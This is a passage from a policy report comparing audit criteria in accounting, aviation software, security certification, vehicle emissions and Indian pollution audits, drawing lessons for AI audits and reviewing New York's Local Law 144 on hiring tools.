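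But ForHumanity's reading understates the weakness of the 3% test. If independent investors had controlled Chewco and risked the full $11.5 million, Chewco would have passed, and even an independent auditor would have had little ground to object under that test. Enron would still have guaranteed a loan about 21 times as large as the investors' stake, and JEDI's debts would still have been missing from Enron's accounts. Andersen's conflict of interest can help explain why a violation went unnoticed for four years, but not why the rule would have permitted something almost as misleading.

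### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, read a boundary into guidance that FASB had written as an illustration. Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a bank hands over bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. Because the bank gets the same or equivalent bonds back, a repo is normally accounted for as a loan, and both the bonds and the debt stay on the bank's balance sheet.

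Under FASB's rules at the time, a bank could record a repo as a sale if it had given up control of the bonds. One condition for keeping control was having enough cash to buy "substantially all" of a replacement if the other party failed to return the bonds. FASB's guidance gave 98% as a typical level that met this condition. In an ordinary repo, a bank handed over bonds worth $102 for every $100 it received, so it had 98% of the cost of replacing them. In the transaction its staff called Repo 105, Lehman handed over $105 worth instead, so it had only 95%. It concluded that it had given up control and recorded the loan as a sale.

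For example, suppose a small bank has $1,000 million of assets, $950 million of debt and $50 million of equity. At the end of a quarter, it uses Repo 105 to exchange $105 million of bonds for $100 million of cash, which it uses to repay other debts. The bonds leave its accounts, and the bank records a $5 million asset for its right to buy them back cheaply.

| (in $ million) | Assets | Debt | Equity | Assets divided by equity |
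|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 20 |
| After an ordinary repo | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 20 |
| After Repo 105 | 900 | 850 | 50 | 18 |
| After buying the bonds back | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 20 |

The bank looks safer on the day it reports, but a few days later its finances are as they were before, apart from interest. An ordinary repo would have been cheaper, so the main benefit was looking safer.

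At the end of May 2008, before its bankruptcy that September, Lehman did this with $50.4 billion of assets. By its own preferred measure, it reported $327.8 billion of net assets and $27.2 billion of equity, a ratio of 12.1. Adding back the $50.4 billion raises net assets to $378.2 billion and the ratio to 13.9.

Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman had not found an American law firm willing to confirm that the transfers were sales. It had instead relied on a London firm's opinion under English law and moved the bonds through its London subsidiary. Valukas did not settle whether the accounting had broken FASB's rule, but he found enough evidence for a claim that, even if it had not, Lehman had misled investors by never telling them about the transactions. The broad duty not to mislead could cover conduct that the precise rule may have allowed,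 although in this case only after the bank had collapsed.

### How lawmakers and accountants responded

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which mostly addressed incentives. It requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' accounts, and a committee of each company's board to hire the auditor and approve its services. Auditing firms used to review one another's work, but the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them.

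The Act also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The ban is narrower than ForHumanity's paraphrase, under which auditors may receive no other benefit from the relationship. An auditor may still give tax advice, for instance, if the committee approves. The company also still pays the auditor.

The Act required the SEC to study whether American accounting should rely more on principles. In the 2003 study, the SEC's staff recommended "objectives-oriented" standards, which state their purpose, include enough detail for consistent use, and have few exceptions and no percentage tests. The staff argued that companies can use standards full of bright lines as a "roadmap" for avoiding the purpose of a rule, but that accountants need more guidance than a principle alone provides.

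Their main example was the merger of two companies. Under an old rule, a buyer that met 12 conditions could record the other company's assets at their existing book value instead of the price it had paid. One condition was that it acquire at least 90% of the other company in exchange for shares. Suppose the buyer pays $1,000 for a company whose books show assets of $400, and that company earns $300 a year. If the buyer gets 90% and meets the other conditions, it reports the full $300. At 89%, it has to record the extra $600 as a cost of $100 a year over, say, six years, so it reports $200 a year even though the cash and the business are the same.

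The SEC staff also argued that detailed rules don't remove judgement, because accountants still have to decide which of many exceptions applies. For derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), they had more than 800 pages of guidance to search. The Braithwaites found much the same among American nursing-home inspectors. But the SEC staff supported their argument with examples, and acknowledged that nobody could test their proposal directly before adopting it.

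FASB replaced the three boundaries in different ways. In 2003 it dropped the 3% test and asked mainly who would bear an entity's losses. It presumed that equity below 10% was too little, but did not let companies assume that more than 10% was enough. In 2011 it removed the condition about replacement cash that Lehman had used.

For leases, both boards changed the consequences of falling on either side of the boundary. Since 2019, listed companies have had to put nearly all leases longer than 12 months on their balance sheets, under IFRS 16 or its American counterpart. The leases at $172,000 and $173,000 a year would now both appear as debts of about $900,000. American companies still sort leases into two types, which affects how they spread the cost over time. The American standard defines the types using the words "major part" and "substantially all", but FASB's guidance accepts 75% and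 90% as one reasonable interpretation. The old numbers do much less harm there because they no longer determine whether a lease appears on the balance sheet.

The 12-month limit is itself a bright line, and a company could stay within it by signing a series of one-year leases. Doing so is risky for anything the company can't easily replace, such as its headquarters. A boundary is harder to exploit when staying on the right side of it means giving up something valuable.

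### Whether imprecise standards restrain companies

In a survey by Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), 253 auditors at one of the five largest firms recalled 515 attempts by clients to manage earnings, that is, to report the profit the clients wanted. Managers tended to design transactions around a standard when it was precise, as with the leases, and to rely on a convenient judgement, such as a low estimate of bad loans, when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when the method suited the standard in this way than when it didn't.

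On this evidence, making a standard vaguer changes how people evade it but does not stop them. However, the survey could include only attempts that the auditors had noticed and remembered, and all the auditors worked for the same firm.

In experiments by Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), experienced preparers of company accounts classified a lease for a company that would look better if the lease stayed off its balance sheet. Some used a more precise standard that contained percentages, and others used a less precise one. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet. The researchers also varied the strength of the board committee overseeing the accounts. A strong committee made participants with the precise standard less likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet, but made little difference to the others, who were already more cautious.

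A second experiment suggested that people with the less precise standard worried more that regulators or courts would question their decision. If that worry explains the result, a vague standard works only where somebody is likely to challenge the company. The participants were used to American regulators and lawsuits, so a vague criterion may do much less in a voluntary AI audit, where no regulator or court is likely to question the audit's result. They also had no bonus or job at stake, so the experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

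Defenders of precise rules usually reply that they protect honest companies from lawsuits and make accounts easier to compare. Some evidence supports the first claim. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2012) found that rules-based standards were associated with fewer shareholder lawsuits, but not with how the lawsuits ended. The SEC's staff thought the fear of litigation was exaggerated, and that companies could reduce the risk under broader standards by documenting their reasons at the time and disclosing their method. That may be good legal advice, but following it costs money, as Kaplow's analysis would predict.

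The SEC's staff called the benefit of bright lines for comparison "illusory", because two nearly identical transactions can look completely different. That is true of leases at 89.5% and 90.1%, which fall on opposite sides of the 90% rule. But under a vague standard, two companies with identical leases can also report them differently if their accountants disagree. An investor who knows the rule can at least look for the missing leases in the footnotes and adjust for them, which is harder when the difference comes from an accountant's judgement.

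### How often audits fall short

American financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, separate auditing standards and a public inspector, the PCAOB, so their record gives some idea of what AI auditors might achieve with similar support. Each year the PCAOB examines parts of several hundred audits. It reports a "Part I.A deficiency" when it believes the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence.

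The table combines figures from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*, the PCAOB, and Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which together audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market.

| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, all firms | Deficient audits, Big Four |
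|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

In 2025 the PCAOB examined 780 audits by 143 firms. The share with faults ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 58% at foreign firms outside the global networks. The PCAOB reports audits of brokerage firms separately, and inspectors found faults in 66% of those they selected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

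These rates don't apply to all audits, because the PCAOB chooses most of its cases by risk. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, note that the PCAOB picks only some at random. The rate across all audits is probably lower, but nobody can calculate it from these figures.

The sharp improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, and Ho and Flook report that the firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is sceptical. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. During the same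 period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Auditing firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and Kramer suspects that the board removed some of them, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

Favouritism towards the Big Four can't be the whole explanation, because some smaller firms improved even more. Jha reports that the rate fell from 52% to 18% at the annually inspected American firms outside the global networks. Either auditing improved in much of the industry at once, or the inspectors became more lenient or chose easier cases. The PCAOB's chairman has said its staff are still trying to identify the causes. Having a second team inspect a sample of the same audits would help settle the question, as it did for restaurants in King County.

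A deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. The center represents the auditing profession, but the distinction is fair. An auditor who forgets to check a bank balance has broken an auditing standard even if the balance is right. The low number of corrections is weak evidence that the other 311 sets of accounts were sound, because somebody has to find an error before a company can correct it, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence is less likely to find one.

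## Safety, environmental and security certification

The PCAOB faults auditors who gather too little evidence, but financial auditing standards let auditors decide much of what counts as enough. Criteria in aviation, computer security, card payments and vehicle emissions leave less to the auditor because they specify which records or tests the auditor should rely on.

### Aircraft software

Most companies that write software for airliners follow DO-178C, which RTCA, an American non-profit, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lets companies show compliance in other ways, but a company that chooses DO-178C must follow every part that applies (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

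A separate safety assessment first gives the software a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of them someone independent must check. The totals and coverage rules below come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

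| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Checked independently | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No coverage rule |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No coverage rule |

One objective is that "Source Code complies with low-level requirements", which are the detailed descriptions programmers work from. At Level C, programmers can check their own code against these descriptions. At Levels B and A, someone else must check it, but that person can be a colleague, so the check is less independent than an auditor's. The developer records the results in a document called Software Verification Results, which the aviation authority or an engineer acting for it can inspect.

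The coverage rules specify how thorough the tests must be. Suppose an airliner's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, should open only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. If the programmer types "or" instead of "and", pulling the lever in flight would open them.

| Coverage rule | Tests that satisfy it | Do they find the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement runs (Level C) | On the ground, lever pulled | No |
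| The decision comes out both ways (Level B) | On the ground, lever pulled; in flight, lever not pulled | No |
| Each condition changes the result by itself (Level A) | In flight, lever not pulled; on the ground, lever not pulled; in flight, lever pulled | Yes, because the reversers open in the last two tests |

The coverage rule at Levels B and C lets a developer stop without running the missing tests, though a careful tester may well run them anyway. The Level A rule is also practical. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

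DO-178C sets objectives for software instead of a maximum failure rate, because nobody can measure failure rates as low as safety-critical functions require. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for a function such as flight control as one failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing, an auditor would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one computer.

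It is hard to tell how good a substitute DO-178C's objectives are. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the argument that meeting the objectives makes software acceptably safe. For most objectives, they found no stated reason. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but it did not agree on why, and agreed even less on why an objective belonged to one level and not another. People can evidently agree on a criterion without agreeing on its purpose. But an assessor who doesn't know what an objective is for will have trouble judging unusual evidence, and Holloway and Graydon suspect that this contributes to the differences applicants report among assessors. Some of the wording is also loose. For example, requirements must be "accurate", but DO-178C does not define the word.

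Levy and Perl cite a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178C. However, the standard covers whether software meets its requirements and relies on a separate process to make sure those requirements are safe. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing's safety assessment had also rated this kind of failure below catastrophic, and underrating a failure's severity makes every later check less strict.

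### One login rule in two security standards

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards, supplies requirement templates with blanks. The template for failed logins requires a product to detect a specified number of failed attempts and then take a specified action. One vendor could fill in "3" and "lock the account", while another could fill in "1,000" and "make a note in the log". Both criteria would be measurable and binary, but the second would protect hardly anyone.

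To prevent this, groups of governments, vendors and laboratories write protection profiles, which fill in or restrict the blanks for one type of product. The profile for network devices, such as routers, comes with prescribed evaluation activities. For the login rule, the evaluator sets the permitted number of failures, enters that many wrong passwords, and then enters the right one, which the device must reject. If the lock is temporary, the evaluator tries the right password again just before the lock should end and just after. Laboratories that follow these steps have little room to disagree about the result. The vendor pays the laboratory, but a national certification body reviews the work before it issues a certificate.

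A buyer still has to read the profile to learn what conditions a certificate assumes. In 2002, Windows 2000 was certified at the fourth of seven assurance levels, which measure how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. The profile it met assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The certificate was accurate, but a company could learn little from it about what would happen once its computers were on the internet.

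The payment-card industry's standard, PCI DSS, applies to organisations that handle card data, and the card companies enforce it by contract. Version 4 also requires a company to lock an account after at most 10 failed login attempts, and to keep it locked for at least 30 minutes or until the user has proved their identity. The standard lists the test next to the requirement. The assessor examines the system's settings to verify both numbers. This test is quicker than the one for routers because the assessor doesn't have to enter wrong passwords, but it is weaker because a setting may not work.

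The PCI DSS lockout rule allows an attacker about 480 guesses a day on one account, which is enough to find a four-digit PIN within three weeks but far too few to find a random 12-character password. However, an attacker can try one common password on each of 10,000 accounts without locking any of them. A company can therefore pass without meeting the rule's stated objective, that nobody can get in by guessing a password. This is one reason the standard also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for access to card data.

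When a requirement states its objective, a company can meet it with a documented alternative. A company that has replaced passwords with physical security keys can skip the lockout rule if it describes its own control, analyses the risk, and shows by testing that the control achieves the objective. The assessor then has to devise a test for that control. In Kaplow's terms, the company exchanges a precise rule for a broad duty and takes on the extra work of applying it. This is stricter than ForHumanity's SHOULD, which lets a company accept the risk in writing.

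Assessors certified the retailer Target under an earlier version of the standard in September 2013. A few weeks later, thieves began stealing the details of 40 million cards from its systems. Card companies have tended to argue in such cases that the victim was no longer compliant when the attack happened. Because there are hundreds of detailed requirements, investigators can nearly always find a lapse afterwards, so the argument is little help in judging whether the requirements are sufficient.

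### The car that recognised its test

Until 2017, European laboratories tested new car models on rollers. A driver followed a fixed sequence of speeds over 11 km, in just under 20 minutes and at a room temperature of 20 to 30 °C. Under the Euro 6 rules of 2014, a diesel car could emit at most 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The criterion was public, and any competent laboratory could repeat the test. Manufacturers also knew in advance how fast the car would be driven at each second of the test.

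The United States used a similar test with a different cycle. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars there with software that recognised the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the time the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers drives without anyone steering, which almost never happens on a road. Contag and colleagues found in *How They Did It* (2017) that the software also compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. As long as the result stayed close to the curve of a known test cycle, the car treated its exhaust fully. On an ordinary trip the result soon left the curve, and the software reduced the treatment. Emissions on the road were up to 40 times the US limit.

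The discovery came from outside the approval system. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars. It presented new software as a fix, but later admitted in its plea agreement that it had used the software to improve the detection of tests. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the affair has cost the company more than €30 billion.

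Regulators could not have built a case on the numerical emissions limit alone, because the cars met it in the official test. They relied on a separate ban on defeat devices, meaning anything that weakens emission controls in normal driving. Like the duty not to mislead investors in the Lehman case, the ban covered conduct that a numerical limit did not.

In Europe, the gap between laboratory and road emissions extended well beyond one company's fraud. The limit for diesel cars fell by 84% between 2000 and 2014, but the ICCT estimated that emissions on the road fell by only about 40%. Early Euro 6 diesels emitted around seven times the limit on average. Many manufacturers had programmed their cars to reduce exhaust treatment in cold or hot weather, and relied on a legal exception for protecting the engine. Some software treated the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 °C, a range that included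 the 20 to 30 °C used in laboratory tests. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that this software was a defeat device and that the exception was narrow.

Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on public roads. The car drives through towns, countryside and motorways for 90 to 120 minutes while portable equipment measures its emissions. Because this equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's, the EU multiplies the limit by a conformity factor.

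| New models from | Conformity factor | Nitrogen oxides allowed on the road (diesel) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The factor works like a guard band that favours the manufacturer. Regulators originally attributed only 0.5 of the extra 1.1 to measurement error, and the other 0.6 gave manufacturers time to improve their cars. Combining the two in one number made a political concession look like an allowance for measurement error. A drafter who needs both should state them separately.

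No two road trips are the same, so the new test is somewhat less repeatable. But it is much harder for a car's software to distinguish the test from ordinary driving, and diesels approved under it have shown far lower emissions in roadside measurements. The test still applies only within certain limits, including temperature and altitude, which manufacturers know.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

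Unlike the Volkswagen case, in which the company deceived its testers, the deception in the Indian state of Gujarat came from the auditors who took the measurements. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. The pollution limits are numerical. The system also had strong safeguards on paper, since an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three consecutive years and could lose its licence for a false report.

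Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system over two years in 473 plants, 233 of which they had chosen at random. For these plants, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
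- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers measured a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The table shows the results for dust in boiler smoke, which is limited to 150 mg per cubic metre.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
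|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits: above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Ordinary audits: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed audits: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the ordinary system were apparently inventing readings that would pass without attracting attention. Plants reported paying them about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the cost of taking and analysing all the samples. Across all pollutants, the share of readings reported as compliant in ordinary audits was 29 percentage points higher than the engineers found. The reform reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

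Some firms audited both groups of plants at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the change didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the new rules together, so they could not separate the effect of each, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began.

Plants in the reformed group also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved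 its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Plants were responding to the level at which they expected punishment rather than to the legal limit.

Gujarat's criterion was measurable, binary and clear, which are most of the properties that proponents want for AI audits. Yet more than 40% of the readings violated it, while the auditors' reports showed far fewer violations. The experiment covered one state and one kind of regulation, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the cause, an auditor's dependence on the auditee for the next contract, is just as present when a software company chooses the auditor of its hiring program.

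### When public bodies do the work

Governments can avoid that conflict of interest by auditing companies themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine regimes to see when governments do this. Eight are American and cover airworthiness, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power networks. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. For each regime, the paper examines who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

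In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at all three stages. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only oversees the auditors. Across the nine regimes, public bodies tended to do more where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking a company's claims was expensive, or the information was sensitive. They also tended to do more in industries with few companies, because a regulator can examine a handful of aircraft designs but not every new wireless speaker.

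Stein and colleagues state that they did not measure whether any of the regimes works. They assume that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the conditions in the industry, so their results show where governments have chosen to do the auditing, not whether this made anyone safer. Their measurements are also rough; for instance, they used the number of Google news results to gauge how much the public cares about an industry's risks. A heavily involved government can also delegate much of the work, as the FAA did when it let Boeing employees handle much of the 737 MAX's certification.

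One proposal would let companies choose their own auditors only if the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standardised. The Gujarat experiment suggests that these conditions are not enough. Dust in smoke is a familiar danger with a standard test, but auditors chosen by the plants still made up the results. A regulator that leaves the work to private auditors can at least assign them to companies and repeat some of their tests.

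### Certifying AI

Assigned auditors, repeat tests and evaluation activities written next to each requirement should work for AI much as they do elsewhere, because they don't depend on how the product works inside. The same is true of DO-178C's rules on evidence, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes applying to AI governance documents. Those rules require evidence to support the particular objective it accompanies and to pass review by someone who didn't produce it.

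DO-178C's levels are harder to apply to AI. Engineers can assign them because they know what each function of an aircraft does, and decades of accident investigations have shown what happens when one fails. A language model might write birthday greetings for one customer and operate a chemical plant's valves for another, so an auditor can assign a level only to a particular use. Slow revision is also a problem. RTCA published the previous version of DO-178 in 1992 and didn't update it until 19 years later, while a leading AI model may have a successor within months.

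The coverage rules hardly work for AI. In ordinary software, a programmer writes a line of code to meet a requirement, and a tester can check whether that line has run. In a neural network, what the system has learned is stored in millions of numbers that nobody wrote, and the code mostly multiplies and adds them. A few test images could run every line of a program that recognises runways without revealing much about which runways it misses.

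A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering association, has worked since 2019 on a counterpart for machine learning, ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Its material on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on three years of FAA research, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

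The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is introducing AI rules in stages. It opened a consultation on its first ones in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The proposed rules cover AI that assists people or works with them in a team. EASA planned a second proposal to fit these general rules to particular areas of aviation, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that it was moving in that direction. For more independent systems, EASA (2026) has so far published only draft guidance. The agency also advises regulators to consider its requirements together rather than as separate checklists. This makes sense for safety because good test results mean little if the training data were poor, but it is the opposite of the EDPB's advice to make each criterion checkable by itself.

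Levy and Perl want AI systems to meet a numerical limit on the probability of failure, as whole systems in aviation do. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. An auditor then estimates the system's actual failure rate. For a program that recognises pedestrians, the auditor takes a photo, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the highest score the program gives to a wrong answer for each copy. The auditor fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate the probability that a random alteration would cause an error. The auditor repeats this for a random sample of photos, averages the results and adds a margin of error. The system passes if the total is below the authority's limit.

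This separates the value judgement from the measurement, and the auditor doesn't need access to the program's internals. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions that were small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. But the method relies on the scores following a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow one. The method also covers only random alterations, not deliberate attacks.

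Its precision is far from aviation's, too. The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which an auditor who wants to be 95% confident that the average is within *t* of the true value needs

*n* = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2*t*²)

photos. For a margin of one percentage point, that is about 18,400 photos, and for a tenth of a point it is 1.8 million. A margin of one in a billion would take about 2 × 10¹⁸. The scheme can therefore support a limit of a few failures in a hundred or a thousand, which may be good enough for sorting job applications but not for flying an airliner.

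The authority's choice of inputs matters as much as the limit it sets. A braking system certified only for small changes in brightness can still miss pedestrians in heavy snow, just as diesel cars that passed emissions tests at 20 °C polluted at 5 °C.

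## Two audit laws compared: hiring tools in New York and large platforms in the European Union

New York City and the European Union both require some companies that use AI to have independent audits, but New York's requirements are much more precise. Its Local Law 144, which covers hiring and promotion, prescribes a formula. Many requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers the largest online platforms and search engines, are broad duties, such as reducing risks to society.

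### What New York requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city without a bias audit and the required notices. Such a tool is a program that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion.

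The department's rules define the vague word "substantially". The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

The audit must be less than a year old when the employer uses the tool. It reports impact ratios for each sex, for each racial and ethnic category, and for each combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, a full report contains 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the companies that do. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

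For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This makes the ratio easy to calculate, but it can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 of the men and 240 of the women score above the median. The scoring rates are 52% and 48%, so the published impact ratio would be 0.92. If recruiters interview only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of those are men, the interview rates are 8% for men and 2% for women, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

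The law also leaves out several kinds of discrimination. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case about a hiring algorithm, which had automatically rejected older applicants. The ratios New York requires would not have revealed this, because they don't cover age.

### A metric without a pass mark

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the impact ratio but sets no minimum for it. Lam and colleagues point out that an employer can comply even if its tool doesn't pass the audit. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 complies if it has had the audit, published the summary and sent the notices, though other discrimination laws still apply.

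The binary criterion is therefore whether the employer has published an audit, as in Carrier's 2019 proposal to require disclosure where people could not agree on a limit. The city expected publication to put pressure on employers with biased tools, because applicants could avoid them and the EEOC could investigate them. But applicants who need a job may not be able to avoid these employers, and the published audit doesn't show whether the employer's human recruiters are any fairer than the tool.

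### Fourteen criteria for one law

Lam and colleagues, who all worked for the auditing firm BABL AI, turned the law into 14 criteria.

| Group | Criteria | What the auditor checks | Explicitly in the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact analysis | 8 | The employer or vendor has defined the tool, data, groups and favourable outcome, and has disclosed the ratios and tested differences in selection rates for statistical significance | Partly; the law requires the ratios but not the significance test |
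| Governance | 3 | Someone is accountable for the risk of bias, has clear duties and has carried them out | No |
| Risk assessment | 3 | The company has completed an assessment that identifies and evaluates the relevant risks | No |

Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor can't trust the ratios without the other two groups. In their example, a tool lists applicants on numbered pages, and recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. If a risk assessment identifies this problem, the auditor knows to check whether the ratio accounts for it. The auditor also reviews choices that affect the result, such as whether "selected" means interviewed or hired.

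The additional criteria make the audit more useful but less precise. One requires "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", the kind of wording the EDPB tells drafters to avoid. The criterion on statistical significance refers to the federal Uniform Guidelines, which US agencies are now abandoning.

Competition makes the extra work hard to sustain. An employer that finds 14 criteria too demanding can still comply with the law by hiring an auditor who only calculates the ratios. Lam and colleagues warn of this "opinion shopping" and add that an auditor who adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business.

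### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, for up to half an hour per employer, as a determined applicant might. The students' findings, together with replies from the employers, produced these totals:

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
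| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University students, so it may not represent other employers, such as those that hire warehouse workers. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may use one that the law doesn't cover, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

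The definition of a covered tool makes such an answer easy to give. Suppose an employer bases its decisions 34% on a tool's score, 33% on experience and 33% on an interview. The score has the most weight, so the employer needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 33% and raises the interview's to 34%, it no longer needs one, provided the score cannot overrule other conclusions. Applicants would hardly notice the change and couldn't check the weights. The old 90% test for leases had the same weakness.

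Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In interviews for a companion study, auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

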